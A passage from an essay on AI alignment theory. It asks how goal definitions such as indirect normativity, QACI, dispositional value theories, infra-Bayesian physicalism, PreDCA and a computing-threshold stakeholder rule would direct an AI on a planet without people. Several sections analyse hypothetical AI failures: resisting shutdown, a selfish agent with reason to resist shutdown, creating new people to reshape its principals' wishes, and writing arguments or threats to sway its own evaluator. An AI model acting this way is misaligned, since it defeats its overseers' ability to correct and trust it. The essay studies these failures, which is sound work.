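Passivity is attractive if people might return, because an AI that leaves the ice frozen can melt it later, but it can't put the graves back once they're gone. According to welfarism, passivity also loses nothing of value if the planet is truly empty and will stay so. But "doing nothing" could mean waiting with the power on, letting a current task finish or switching off, and these can have very different results.

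In Nayebi's single-round game, inaction by definition leaves the world unchanged. A real planet changes on its own, so if an AI does nothing while a flood rises, animals will die.

Harms noticed that an AI concerned with its principal's power at every future time might refuse to use resources, or even to shut down when told to, because the principal might want something different later. For the same reason, an AI that expected people to return could wait for a million years, leaving the planet untouched and letting the herds starve even though it had food stored.

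*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) discusses giving an AI the goal of being shut down, partly as a safeguard, since an AI that could reach its own off-button would press it. This breaks the 2015 condition against AIs pressing their own buttons, but it doesn't need a person to give the order, so the AI wouldn't wait forever as Nayebi's would.

Switching off is safe only if nothing depends on the AI. Carey and Everitt warn that it could be dangerous to switch off a system that directly controls an electricity network. Hudson notes that a society might depend on AI so heavily that shutting it down would be worse than tolerating the harm it causes. Suppose the AI on our planet has built a dam above the herds' pasture and adjusts its gates every day. If the AI shuts down, the dam will eventually burst. The AI could reasonably have done nothing before it built the dam, but switching off now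 wouldn't return it to that position.

Anthropic's constitution acknowledges that ruling out resistance to human oversight has drawbacks, including in cases where resisting would be ethical. One reason for accepting them is that people can't yet verify whether an AI's judgement deserves their trust. Where there are no people and never will be, nobody needs protection from an AI's poor judgement, but the animals could still suffer from its mistakes. A cautious AI might therefore do only what is needed to keep the herds safe, such as draining the reservoir slowly, before it shuts down.

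Carey and Everitt say that an AI should ideally shut down by ending its influence on the world and responsibly returning control to the user. The AI at the dam has no user to return control to, so it would have to decide how much water to leave behind.

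## Goals that define value by a human who need not be present

The AI at the dam could decide how much water to leave based on what a particular person would have thought best, even if that person had died long ago or never lived on the planet. Several proposals define an AI's goal this way, specifying the human as a mathematical or historical object, such as a model of a brain or a file that somebody once wrote a response to. The goal can then assign a value to worlds in which that human doesn't exist, just as we can ask what Napoleon would have thought of the internet.

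The robot in an assistance game also pursues what a human wants, but it has to learn this from evidence in its environment. The goals in this section instead define how to work out what the human wants.

### A person with unlimited time to think

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano 2012) sets out such a goal. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for specifying an AI's values through a process that would arrive at them, instead of listing them. Christiano didn't consider his version an adequate solution to controlling AI, but as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

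The definition uses a mathematical model of a particular person's brain, $H$, and an imaginary computer with no limits on its memory or speed, $T$. Researchers record neuroimaging data from the person, and the definition searches through possible models for one that explains the data. It then places $H$ in a simulated environment with access to $T$ and lets the simulated person think for as long as they need. They can create a pleasant workplace and simulate colleagues to help them. Eventually they output a number, $U$, and the AI's goal is to make $U$ as high as possible.

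The AI can affect $U$ because the person can use $T$ to simulate the AI's world, see what the AI does there and choose the number accordingly. If the person would output 0.9 on seeing the polar ice left alone and 0.2 on seeing it melted, the AI should leave it alone. Christiano gives a simpler version in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, where each possible world $w$ has its own value:

$$U(w)=\text{how good I would judge } w \text{ to be after an idealised process of reflection}$$

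The person judging $w$ doesn't have to be in it, so $U(w)$ can have a value even if $w$ contains nobody. Christiano also describes a version in which the reflecting person judges the AI's possible actions instead of whole worlds. The person then has to work out each action's consequences, but only as well as the AI can.

Nobody could run this calculation in full. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post critical of the proposal, compares $U$ to the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which is easy to define but very hard to calculate exactly. We still know that fewer than half of those numbers are prime. Similarly, an AI might be confident that torturing someone would lower $U$ without knowing what $U$ is.

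An objection in the discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano's summary of the idea, shows that the AI might not even know that much. The objection replaces the brain data in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to calculate from the data but practically impossible to reverse. A search with unlimited computing power would still recover the data, so the definition picks out the same person and the same $U$. But a real AI that couldn't break the hash could deduce nothing about what the person wanted. One reply is that the AI could use the models people already have of each other, or ask people directly. On a planet without people or their records, it could do neither. $U$ would be the same as on Earth, but the AI might have no idea how to raise it.

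The AI might then try to calculate $U$ by brute force. Another participant worried that the attempt could use up the universe. On our planet, the AI might cover the herds' pasture with computers and then discover that the person would have wanted the pasture left alone. An AI that is good at reasoning about $U$ might foresee this and build its computers somewhere less harmful, but it may not know enough to do so at the start.

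Even a definition that specifies a human exactly may fail to determine $U$, because the person might accidentally start a program that never finishes and so never output a number. The definition could cut off any program that runs for more than a million years, but Christiano wants the person to be able to run longer ones eventually.

### Everyone's wishes at once

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the result could depend on whose brain we model, at what age, in what environment and for how long. Even leaving hunger out of the model is an ethical decision, because people think less clearly when hungry, but someone who could never go hungry might have less sympathy for those who do. The post favors coherent extrapolated volition, partly because it seems more democratic.

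Yudkowsky's proposal takes humanity as its input instead of one person, and outputs whatever people would largely agree they wanted if they knew more and had more time to think.

Suppose Ana wants to melt the ice for water, while Ben and Carla want to protect the graves in it. If Ana would change her mind on learning about the graves, their extrapolated wishes agree and the AI leaves the ice frozen. If she would still want to melt it, the AI has much less guidance. It is hard to predict how often people would agree. In the discussion of *The formal goal is a pointer*, one participant was 60 per cent confident that even Mao Zedong and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried would end up with nearly the same values if they were rational enough. By that estimate, there is a 40 per cent chance that it matters a great deal whose values we extrapolate.

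"Humanity" could mean everyone alive when the AI acts or everyone alive on a fixed date, such as the day it was switched on. Under the first definition, extinction leaves the AI with no wishes to extrapolate, and the AI can change its own goal by changing who is alive. A fixed date avoids both problems, but the AI then needs good records of people who may be long dead. Including animals, as Moret proposes, would give the AI something to extrapolate in a world without people, but only if animals lived there.

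### A person found through a file

Modeling one person's brain is hard, and modeling everyone's is harder. Tamsin Leake, of the alignment research group Orthogonal, proposes using a single recorded event instead. Before the AI starts, a user receives a large file of random data and sends back an answer. The AI's goal then depends on what the user *would* have answered if the file had contained a real question. Leake calls this a question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI.

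The random file works like an address for the user's world. If it were only 20 bits long, an AI would find a match by chance in about one of every million places it looked. Leake suggests a file of several gigabytes, which is very unlikely to exist anywhere else.

Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, turn the idea into mathematics. The inputs are the question file, two "observation" files that help the AI work out where it is, and a way to simulate possible universes. The observation files might include the AI's own code and a copy of Wikipedia. The calculation then has five steps:

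1. Simulate universes from every possible starting state, giving more weight to simpler ones.
2. Find moments when a universe contains the files, with the question coming before the AI's launch. To find a file, a program has to split the state of the universe into the file and everything else, and another has to put them back together. Simpler and faster programs get more weight.
3. Replace the random file with a question of the same length, such as a request for a good way to score actions.
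4. Run the altered universe forwards until it contains an answer with the right digital signature.
5. Read the answer as a mathematical function that scores each action the AI could take.

The AI combines the scores from all the places where it might have found the user, and chooses an action that it expects to score well. A user with only a day to think can pass their notes to another simulated interval, and this can repeat until an answer begins with a phrase marking it as final. Leake therefore sees QACI as a way to implement coherent extrapolated volition, although it starts with a single user. *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* acknowledges that the AI would maximise diamonds if the humans in the interval wanted that.

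Because the interval ends before the AI starts, nothing the AI does can change the user, and the AI ignores any later change of mind. Leake expects a sensible user to allow for this by asking for a future in which people can keep reflecting on their values, instead of listing their current tastes. But if everyone then died out, nobody would be left to reflect, so the AI would have guidance only if the user had also allowed for that.

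### Judging other worlds as we actually are

Philosophers have a similar way to judge worlds without people. *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989) discusses theories that explain value by what we would favour under suitable conditions. According to Lewis, a thing of the right kind is a value exactly when we would be inclined to value it under ideal conditions. He takes valuing something to mean wanting to want it, so a smoker who wishes they didn't crave cigarettes doesn't value them. Conditions are ideal, roughly, when we imagine the thing as fully and vividly as possible. We can imagine an uninhabited planet this way without being on it.

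But Lewis also has to say who "we" are. Let $E_G(w)$ be how good the people in group $G$ would judge world $w$ to be under ideal conditions. Let $P(w)$ be the people who ever live in $w$, and let $@$ stand for the actual world. There are then two ways to judge $w$:

$$V_{\text{local}}(w)=E_{P(w)}(w)\qquad V_{\text{rigid}}(w)=E_{P(@)}(w)$$

The local reading defines value in each world by what that world's own inhabitants would value. The rigid reading uses *rigid reference*, which means choosing the evaluators from the actual world and keeping them the same for every world. Ordinary language also does this, as when "Bea could have been taller than she is" compares the height Bea might have had with her actual height, not with the height she would have had in that case.

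Suppose an AI melts a planet's ice and drowns its herds in a universe where no human ever lives. On the local reading, $P(w)$ is empty, so we cannot use the definition to judge the AI. On the rigid reading, we imagine the flood and judge it ourselves, and most of us would presumably conclude that the world would be better if the AI had left the ice alone.

The two readings can also disagree about a world whose people have died out. Perhaps they loved the open sea and would have valued melting the ice, even after careful thought about the herds. Melting it would then be good on the local reading but might be bad on the rigid one. The rigid reading doesn't force us to overrule them, which might seem arrogant, because we may value people getting the future they hoped for.

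The rigid reading has an advantage when an AI can change what people want. In the earlier example, an AI could create 100 people who wanted the ice to melt and then claim to be doing what its principals wanted. Creating them could help make the melting good if value is local, but if value is rigid, their wishes matter only as much as we would think they should.

### Why our values and not someone else's

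The drawback of the rigid reading is that value seems to depend on which people happen to be actual. Lewis doubted that rigid reference removes this worry. He noted that we might have been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze while using the word "value" in the same way. It would then have been true for us to say that seasickness was a value. The sea-lovers could likewise apply the rigid reading from their own world and conclude that our frozen planet would be better melted.

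Yudkowsky's *By Which It May Be Judged* suggests a reply. If three people find a pie and nothing else about them is relevant, a fair division gives each of them a third. On this account, fairness is a fixed logical function that we can apply to a situation whether or not anyone divides the pie fairly. If people had used "fair" to mean that the tallest person gets everything, the function we call fairness would still give each of them a third, just as the number seven would still be odd if we had used the word "seven" for the number eight.

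I think this shows that our standard doesn't change when we apply it to other worlds, but it doesn't show that our standard is better than the sea-lovers'. Their function is also fixed, and it favours melting the ice. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants value to be the same for every possible judge. It matters less for defining alignment, which many people already treat as a relation to someone. On the rigid reading, an AI that protects the ice is aligned with us, and we can say so without claiming that the sea-lovers are mistaken.

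The actual people may not agree either. Egan (2012) explains in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* that if a thing is a value only when everyone would respond to it in the right way, there may be no values at all, but if it is enough for some people to respond that way, things will be values for some people and not for others. Ana's disagreement with Ben and Carla raises the same difficulty. Rigid reference doesn't resolve it, because it fixes which people count but not how to combine their judgements.

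Being right about value also isn't enough to make an AI act well. Smith argues in his part of the symposium that someone who judges an action desirable will have some motive to do it, unless they are irrational. A dispositional theory can explain this for us, because the dispositions that determine value are our own. They aren't the AI's, so it could know exactly what we would value on an uninhabited planet and still have no desire to bring it about, unless its designers had made that its goal. Even then, the goal needn't be to maximise what we value. As *What Would Lewis Do?* points out, Lewis thought consequentialism was "all wrong as everyday ethics".

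### Persuading someone who doesn't exist

An AI might try to influence the hypothetical person instead of doing what they would want. In Christiano's version, the person has to look at what the AI does before choosing a number. The AI could therefore write an argument or a threat to that person on the surface of an uninhabited planet.

One suggestion in the discussion of Christiano's proposal is that the person should start without any information about the AI and look at such information only after learning enough to do so safely. Another participant distinguishes between controlling the final number, which the AI is supposed to do by acting well, and controlling the people who decide how to calculate it. Similarly, a student's answers should affect their mark, but the student shouldn't be able to bribe the examiner. QACI separates these two kinds of control further. Leake wants the program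 that defines the scores to take no input, so that its true result is settled in advance, and the opening question is fixed so that the AI can't word it to mislead the user. The risk of manipulation could return if the user simulated the AI while working on an answer.

The hypothetical person could also define value badly without any influence from the AI. Someone who finds an infinitely powerful computer on their desk will soon realise they are in a hypothetical situation. Christiano thinks this discovery might change their view of how much hypothetical people matter. If they are selfish, they might want the AI to look after them and their simulated colleagues instead of anyone outside the simulation. On a planet without people, the AI might then replace the herds with computers that run the simulation.

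*On the limits of idealized values* argues more generally that our hypothetical selves have no authority over what we value unless we choose to give it to them. The designers of an AI can make that choice, and they may be able to reverse it while they are alive. After they die, the AI will go on obeying the hypothetical person even if the result would have horrified its designers.

### When there is nothing for the goal to point to

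These proposals mostly still work when people are outside the agent's world or have died out, but their results differ when people never existed. The table shows whether each definition gives an answer, as inferred from the definition itself, not whether the AI could work that answer out.

| Definition | People are outside | People died out | People never existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's $U$ | Yes | Yes | Yes, if something supplies $H$ |
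| Extrapolated volition of people alive in the AI's world now | No | No | No |
| Extrapolated volition of people on a fixed date | Yes, if it counts outsiders | Yes | No |
| QACI | Yes, if the search includes their world | Yes | Only from another universe |
| Local value | No | Yes, if the dead count | No |
| Rigid value | Yes | Yes | Yes, if we are the judges |

QACI handles human extinction especially well, because it relies on a person in the past. It also works if the AI is inside a simulation and its designers are outside, since Leake and Persson's formula considers all computable universes, including the one that contains the designers' computer.

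If we limit the search to a universe that never contained the user, QACI has no real file to find. Leake and Persson rescale the user's possible answers so that a hard-to-find answer counts in full, but rescaling has no effect when there are no answers, so every action scores 0 if the search finds no match.

False matches could be worse than no match. The formula gives every program some weight, so even a program that carries its own copy of the file, and so "finds" it in any rock, gets a tiny weight. Say the real user has a weight of 0.01 and would score leaving the ice at 0.9 and melting it at 0.2, while a false match with a weight of one in a billion reverses those scores. In the user's universe, leaving the ice wins by about 0.009 to 0.002. In a universe without the user, both totals are tiny, but melting the ice scores four and a half times as much as leaving it, so an AI that maximises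 its score will melt it. The digital signature makes such false matches much less likely, but an AI comparing actions can't ignore a score just because it is small.

If the search covers every possible universe, it may find a real user in one where people existed. But that user would be scoring actions for an AI in their own world. Leake suggests the action could be a computer command. The same command that starts a helpful second AI on Earth might open the dam's gates on the planet without people.

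Christiano's $U$ doesn't have this problem, because its definition contains the brain data. An AI in a universe without people could have that data in its goal by chance, or by stipulation in a thought experiment, and $U$ would be as well defined there as it is here. The goal "do what the actual people would value" would fail there, because "actual" would refer to the AI's own universe, which has no people. A goal can apply our standard in such a universe only if it contains a description of us.

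Nothing in a universe without people would make our description the right one to use, though. A model of a sea-lover's brain would define a goal just as precisely, and the AI would have no reason to prefer $H$ to that model. We can call $H$ the better choice only because we are judging that universe from our own.

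## Definitions that find their stakeholders by computation

We could give an AI a general test for finding the beings it should serve, instead of building a description of one person into its goal. Two proposals do this by treating minds as computations. Vanessa Kosoy's test selects agents who could have prevented the AI from existing. Adam Chlipala's selects anything that does enough computation in a sufficiently unified way. An AI could apply either test on a planet where nobody has ever lived, though it might not find anyone.

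### Preferences about what the universe computes

We can compare an AI's goal with someone else's only if both are defined over the same things, and reward functions often aren't. Suppose one AI on our planet has a camera and gets a reward for white pixels, while another has a thermometer and gets a reward for low readings. Both seem to be protecting the ice, but one function takes images as input and the other takes temperatures, so we can't say whether the functions are equal. Comparing an AI with a human is harder still, because we would first have to decide whether a human's observations are the light reaching the retina or the signals reaching the brain.

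An *environment-free definition* avoids this by using a domain that all environments share, so it doesn't assume what any of them contains. Kosoy and Alexander Appel offer such a domain in their theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism, where an agent's preferences are about which computations the universe runs.

"Infra-Bayesian" refers to how the agent handles uncertainty. Kosoy told Filan (2022), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, that the approach is meant for situations where we can't assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. An AI inside the world is always in this situation, because it can't hold a full description of something larger than itself. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore considers a set of probability distributions and picks the action with the highest worst-case expected value. Suppose crossing a frozen lake is worth 10 if the ice holds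 and −10 if it breaks, and going round is worth 2. An AI that gives the ice a 0.7 chance of holding expects 4 from crossing, so it crosses. An infra-Bayesian AI that only knows the chance is between 0.5 and 0.8 expects 0 from crossing in the worst case, so it goes round.

"Physicalism" here means that the agent treats itself as one more part of the universe. Let $\mathcal P$ be a set of programs and $\Sigma$ the set of possible outputs. An element $\gamma$ of $\Gamma=\Sigma^{\mathcal P}$ lists an output for every program, whether or not it is the right one. One list might give 63 for $7\times9$, while another gives 42. Let $\alpha\subseteq\Gamma$ contain all the lists that are consistent with the physical facts. If every list in $\alpha$ gives 63, the universe has run that computation, perhaps because someone used a calculator or laid out 63 stones in a grid. If the lists disagree, nothing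 physical depends on the answer, so the universe hasn't run it. The agent's goal is a loss function, which gives lower numbers to better outcomes:

$$L:\{(\gamma,\alpha):\gamma\in\alpha\}\to\mathbb R$$

Programs can describe minds as well as sums, so how a particular person's brain would respond to a sunset is a question about a program's output. The theory treats the experience as real if the universe runs that program, whether in a brain or a computer.

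To apply this, the agent must work out which programs the universe runs, using a mathematical operation called the *bridge transform*. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp on the planet is lit with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The two probabilities differ by 0.7, so the lamp carries some information about the output. Kosoy and Appel prove that in a case like this, the chance that the universe isn't running the program is at most $1-0.7=0.3$. If the lamp behaved the same way whatever the output, the program might not be running.

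Preferences about physical things must be translated into this form. An agent that wants diamonds needs a theory of physics that defines "diamond". It then cares whether the universe runs computations that simulate diamonds under that theory. Kosoy and Appel note that several definitions might agree in our universe but disagree in others, and they think there is no single right choice. An AI that protects ice would need a similar definition of "ice" before it could apply its goal in a universe with different physics.

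Since all these agents share one domain, two of them have the same goal if they have the same loss function, even if they live in different universes. We could therefore compare the goal of an AI on an uninhabited planet with that of Ben, who wants to protect graves in the ice, even if Ben never existed in the AI's universe. But a shared domain gives us no reason to compare the AI with Ben instead of with someone who wants the ice to melt.

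A selfish goal such as "maximise my own happiness" is a different function for each agent, so Kosoy and Appel let the loss function refer to the agent's source code. In their theory, it makes no difference how many times the universe runs a program. A thousand identical happy minds would therefore be no better than one, which a total utilitarian would probably reject.

A critic of the approach has also pointed out that the bridge transform detects which outputs the physical world has information about, which isn't quite the same as detecting which programs are running. If two programs always give opposite answers, running one also reveals the other's output, so the transform counts both as running. An AI could therefore conclude that a mind exists when the universe has only run a program logically related to it.

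We might also doubt that humans have anything as precise as a loss function. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, replies that calling an AI "aligned" already assumes that people have more or less well-defined values. She compares this with the Sun's centre of mass, which astronomers can use even though it isn't clear exactly which particles belong to the Sun.

### Looking for whoever could have prevented the AI

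An ordinary reinforcement learner takes its own existence for granted. A physicalist agent can ask where it came from, because its source code is one more program that the universe might not have run. Kosoy's proposal, *PreDCA*, uses this to find the people an AI should serve. The name stands for precursor detection, classification and assistance, and the method has four main steps:

1. For each hypothesis about the universe, find the AI's *precursors*, the agents who could have prevented it from existing.
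2. Discard the hypothesis if any precursor is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI.
3. Decide which of the remaining precursors are human.
4. Work out what those humans want, and act on some aggregate of their utility functions.

An agent is a precursor if it could have followed some policy that would have stopped the AI's code from ever running. The engineer who built the AI is a precursor because she could have refused to build it. So is a guard who could have burned down the laboratory. A bear might also count if it could have killed the engineer, which is why a hypothesis isn't suspicious just because its precursors include animals.

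The second step protects the AI from a kind of attack. A powerful agent in another universe could run many simulations of the AI to convince it that it lives in one of them. If this works, the agent can make the simulation reward whatever it wants the AI to do in the real world. The agent could have chosen not to run the simulation, so it is a precursor of the simulated AI. The AI discards hypotheses with such precursors, which removes the agent's influence.

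People who have died out still count as stakeholders. They are precursors because of what they could have done before the AI existed, and dying later doesn't change that. Kosoy remarks that the method might pick out every human who ever lived, and perhaps some early hominids. On our planet, the preferences of the people who buried their dead in the ice would still help determine what happens to it.

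Kosoy notes that PreDCA can't detect an agent as a precursor if the agent's existence depends on the AI's policy. This prevents the AI from creating 100 people who want the ice to melt and then treating them as its principals. But it could also exclude Mira, the last person born on the planet, if the AI was already running the hospitals when she was born. Her wishes would then matter only if earlier people cared about those who came after them.

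Kosoy has tried to close a gap in the definition of a precursor. If, under a hypothesis, it is certain that the engineer built the AI, then supposing she didn't contradicts the hypothesis, and the method may fail to detect her as a precursor. Kosoy suggests also considering vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave the AI's creation uncertain. She also accepts the worry that an AI that became confident about its precursors' values would defer to living users only as far as those values required.

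### When none of the precursors are human

Kosoy's description of PreDCA doesn't cover an AI with no human precursors, so the results here are inferred from its steps. They depend on how the AI came to exist.

If aliens built the AI, they are its precursors but are neither humans nor earlier AIs. Unless the classifier treats them as animals, the AI discards the true hypothesis about its own universe. It may then act on a false hypothesis in which humans built it, and so serve people who never existed while ignoring its makers. PreDCA therefore depends on who built the AI, though this isn't a flaw in a method meant for human engineers.

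Suppose instead that the AI has no precursors, perhaps because it formed by chance. The AI finds nothing suspicious, so it keeps the hypothesis, but it has no utility functions to combine. The weighted sum is therefore 0 for every policy. The result is the same if only animals could have prevented the AI. PreDCA only counts the wishes of human precursors, so the AI could drown those animals without lowering its score.

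An AI usually has more than one hypothesis, however. Say it gives a 0.999 chance to having no precursors and 0.001 to human builders who would value the ice at 0.9 if left frozen and 0.2 if melted. If the AI adds up these values weighted by their probabilities, it gets

$$\text{leave: }0.999\times0+0.001\times0.9=0.0009\qquad \text{melt: }0.999\times0+0.001\times0.2=0.0002$$

The AI leaves the ice alone for the sake of people who almost certainly never existed. Replacing the 0 with any other constant wouldn't change its choice. It also couldn't improve its score by killing everyone, because the people it killed would still have been precursors. The AI in the town could, because it scored a perfect 1 for each day without residents.

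### From precursors to a user

PreDCA later became physicalist superimitation, which Kosoy has since renamed computational superimitation. "Superimitation" means working out an agent's goals from its policy and pursuing them more effectively than the agent does. In this version, the AI looks for one user instead of many precursors. Kosoy leaves the extension to groups for later.

The AI needs a way to decide which of the universe's programs are agents. In a simplified version of Kosoy's measure, the score of a policy $\pi$ is

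$$g_0(\pi)=\sup_U\Big[\min_{\pi'\text{ does at least as well as }\pi\text{ on }U}K(\pi')-K(U)\Big]$$

As in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, $K$ is the length of the shortest description. A policy scores highly if we can describe its goal briefly but need a long program to achieve that goal equally well. If the goal takes 20 bits and the shortest equally good program takes 500, the policy scores at least 480. A rock scores roughly 0, because a very short program is enough to do nothing.

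The measure could miss some powerful agents. In the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader objected that a program that searches through every possible plan may be very short and still achieve its goal extremely well. Kosoy agreed and said a realistic measure would also have to account for how long programs take to run.

The AI identifies the user by looking at who affected it and whom it affected early in its history. For example, it might start up in a room where the user can read everything on its screen and it can watch the user through a camera. No other agent has such a close two-way connection with it. The AI learns what the user wants only from the time before it began to influence them, so it has no reason to change what they want, and their later death doesn't affect what it learns.

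*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says that the AI should discard any hypothesis that contains no user or more than one. In the ice example, this gives the same choice as keeping the hypothesis and scoring every policy 0. Two further points are inferences from the paper. If the AI discards every hypothesis, it has nothing left to maximise, so no policy is better than another. And although Kosoy assumes that the user is human, the test of close contact would also pick out an alien sitting in the room.

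Under Kosoy's accompanying definition, an AI is aligned when it approximately maximises the user's expected utility, starting from the user's own beliefs. The AI can still do better than the user by gathering more evidence. The definition still has meaning after the user has died, but like intent alignment, it is undefined if there never was a user.

Superimitation is still an informal plan. Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* calls it one candidate approach and describes a research group of two people, Kosoy and Appel. The page's appeal for money to hire a third researcher raised nothing. Recent papers that Kosoy has shared concern more basic questions about learning, such as how well an agent can perform when its models give only ranges of probabilities. Kosoy hopes eventually to build a superintelligent AI on these ideas, but first wants a much more developed theory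 and tests on smaller models.

### Why the empty universe had to be the worst

A theory that finds the right people must also be able to represent what they want. The original version of infra-Bayesian physicalism restricted the preferences it could represent by imposing a *monotonicity principle*, under which running more computations can never make the universe worse.

Kosoy illustrates this with an agent that cares only about its experiences of being in a red room and being in a green room. One program represents the agent in the red room and another represents it in the green room. The universe can run neither, either or both. If $L$ is the agent's loss, the principle requires

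$$L(\text{neither})\ge L(\text{red})\ge L(\text{both}),\qquad L(\text{neither})\ge L(\text{green})\ge L(\text{both})$$

So no universe can be worse than the one that runs neither program or better than the one that runs both. The agent may prefer the green room to the red room, but it can't prefer a universe that runs neither program to one where it is in the red room.

The principle comes from the original bridge transform, which can show that the universe runs a program but can never rule that out, because a closer look at the physical world might reveal the program. An infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case, so it has to allow for any unwanted program that might be running undetected.

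We can see the effect by giving the agent preferences that break the rule. Suppose it starts with a loss of 5 when neither program runs, the red room adds 5, and the green room subtracts 4. A result proved by Kosoy and Appel implies that the agent will act as if each universe had the highest loss of any universe that runs the same programs or more:

| Programs the universe runs | Loss the agent was given | Loss it acts on |
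|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 10 |
| Red only | 10 | 10 |
| Green only | 1 | 6 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

The agent hates the red room, but it acts as though an empty universe were equally bad.

These results clash with ordinary preferences. Many people would rather never wake up than be tortured for a century, and according to most theories of population ethics, an empty world is better than one whose only inhabitant is miserable. Under the monotonicity principle, an AI could never treat creating that person as a change for the worse, or regret the existence of another universe, however full of suffering. For a selfish agent, death would be the worst possible outcome, and Kosoy and Appel note that this gives it a reason to resist shutdown.

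Kosoy and Appel considered several responses, including accepting the strange consequences. Perhaps humans aren't perfect physicalists, since evolution had no need to make us so. Perhaps an agent can never be certain that death is the end, so what looks like a preference for death is really a hope for something afterwards. They also considered keeping only the possibilities in which the universe runs as few programs as the evidence allows, but worried that this would interfere with learning.

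Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) adopts a version of this last option, using mathematics that Kosoy devised. Its "conservative" bridge transform keeps the possibilities with the fewest running programs, then adds what it needs to make the result consistent. An agent can now believe that the universe isn't running a program, so it no longer has to plan for every program it can't see. The agent in the table could act on its original losses and prefer the empty universe to the red room. A selfish agent with several copies is also no longer limited to caring about the copy that is best off, as it was in the original theory.

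Ogren acknowledges that this freedom has a drawback. Suppose a program could output 1 or 2, and the physical world has only one possible state. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the program isn't running. If it then learns that the output is 1, it concludes that the program is running. The agent has learned more and now accepts a possibility it had ruled out, which couldn't happen with the original transform. Ogren also says that the theory still lacks an account of how physicalist agents learn.

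In this theory, an agent can't know a program's output for certain unless the universe has run the program. Under both versions, then, an AI can't know exactly what the dead would have felt without someone feeling it. If it works out Mira's response to the melting ice in every detail, that response becomes an experience that someone has had. It could instead reason roughly, as we do when we predict that a friend will dislike a film. An AI that wanted to keep its planet free of people would have to avoid predicting them in full detail.

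Removing the monotonicity principle leaves open how an agent ranks the empty universe. Different agents can rank it differently, so the disagreements in population ethics reappear as disagreements between loss functions.

### Leaving people out of the specification

Chlipala works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. Such a proof is only as good as the specification, and he thinks a specification of human values would be extremely complicated. He compares humans to a legacy system, old software that nobody designed to be understood. If a specification has $N$ parts that can all interact, the number of pairs to check grows roughly with $N^2$, from 45 pairs for ten parts to 4,950 for a hundred.

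He suggests proving something about a larger system instead. Programmers often write software in C, a language with complicated rules. If they also verify the tools that translate C into machine instructions, they can prove that the finished device behaves correctly without mentioning C in the final specification. Any mistake in their account of C is either exposed by the proof or doesn't affect the result. Similarly, an AI could build detailed models of humans even if its top-level specification didn't refer to them.

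The comparison works only if the human part serves a simpler goal. A device can have a purpose that has nothing to do with C, such as opening a gate when someone presses a button. Many people think human welfare is the purpose of alignment, not a component of something else. If they are right, we can't leave it out and expect the proof to reveal our mistakes, because there is no larger goal to check them against.

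Chlipala also objects on philosophical grounds to putting humans at the centre. Life has layers, from cells to organisms to societies, and it isn't obvious to him why values should come from just one of them. He points out that 150 years ago, many writers might have thought it obvious that only their own race deserved consideration. He doesn't think a universal morality will settle the matter, because he regards morality as a product of evolution. The earlier example of the blue aliens is also his.

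He begins his alternative by asking who could think about alignment at all. They would need enough computing power to design an AI that improves itself, but once they have built one, the problem has changed. He thinks the period in between might last only about a thousand years, because evolution is slow compared with engineering. Anyone facing the problem should therefore have roughly similar abilities. A lone human couldn't solve it, so he expects societies of capable individuals to solve it first.

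The rule he arrives at picks out the individuals in such societies. If $C(x)$ is the computing power of a unit $x$ and $I(x)$ is how well its parts work together, we can write it as follows. A unit $x$ counts if

$$C(x)\ge c\quad\text{and}\quad I(x)\ge k$$

and no larger unit containing $x$ also meets both conditions. Chlipala doesn't give numbers for $c$ and $k$ or say how to measure integration. A cell has too little computing power. Half a brain might have enough, but it belongs to a whole brain that also passes, so the rule picks the person.

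A young child's brain may not have reached the threshold, so the rule could exclude some children. Chlipala suggests lowering $c$ or counting beings that will predictably pass it as they develop. But lowering $c$ far enough to include every infant might also include some animals, which the rule was not meant to select.

Supercomputers could easily qualify as individuals under the rule. Chlipala cites an estimate of about $10^{15}$ basic operations per second for a human brain, compared with about $10^{18}$ for the Frontier supercomputer. A supercomputer's parts also work together on a single owner's tasks. He accepts this possibility and hopes that thinking about how the machine's intelligence will develop might make it less troubling.

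Corporations have plenty of computing power if we include their employees' brains, but Chlipala thinks they aren't integrated enough to count as stakeholders. A chief executive has to keep repeating the company's strategy, and teams still carry it out differently. This answer depends on corporations remaining badly coordinated. If a company used brain implants to make its employees work as one, the rule could start counting the company instead of the people inside it.

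The same problem arises for digital minds. Suppose our AI runs a thousand conscious copies of itself on one well-integrated computer. The computer is a larger unit that contains them all, so if it qualifies as a stakeholder, none of the copies does. A rule designed to select people instead of their cells would then exclude the copies just as it excludes cells.

On a lifeless planet, nothing in the landscape reaches the threshold, but the AI might. It would then be its own stakeholder, so it could be aligned while doing whatever it wanted. If we exclude the AI, nobody counts. One of Chlipala's suggestions is not to interfere with those who count, and every policy would then satisfy that, including melting the ice. These conclusions about digital minds and empty planets are inferences from the rule.

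### Who counts under each test

The proposals can give different answers for the same planet. The table shows whose wishes or interests would count directly under each, and most of its entries are inferred from the definitions.

| | PreDCA | Superimitation | Chlipala's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who built the AI and died out | Count | Only the user counts | Don't count |
| Children born after the AI started | Don't count if their births depended on it | Don't count | Count if they pass the threshold |
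| Aliens who built the AI | Don't count, and their hypothesis is discarded | One could be the user | Count if they pass the threshold |
| Grazing herds | Don't count | Don't count | Count only if the threshold is low |
| The AI itself | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts if it passes the threshold |

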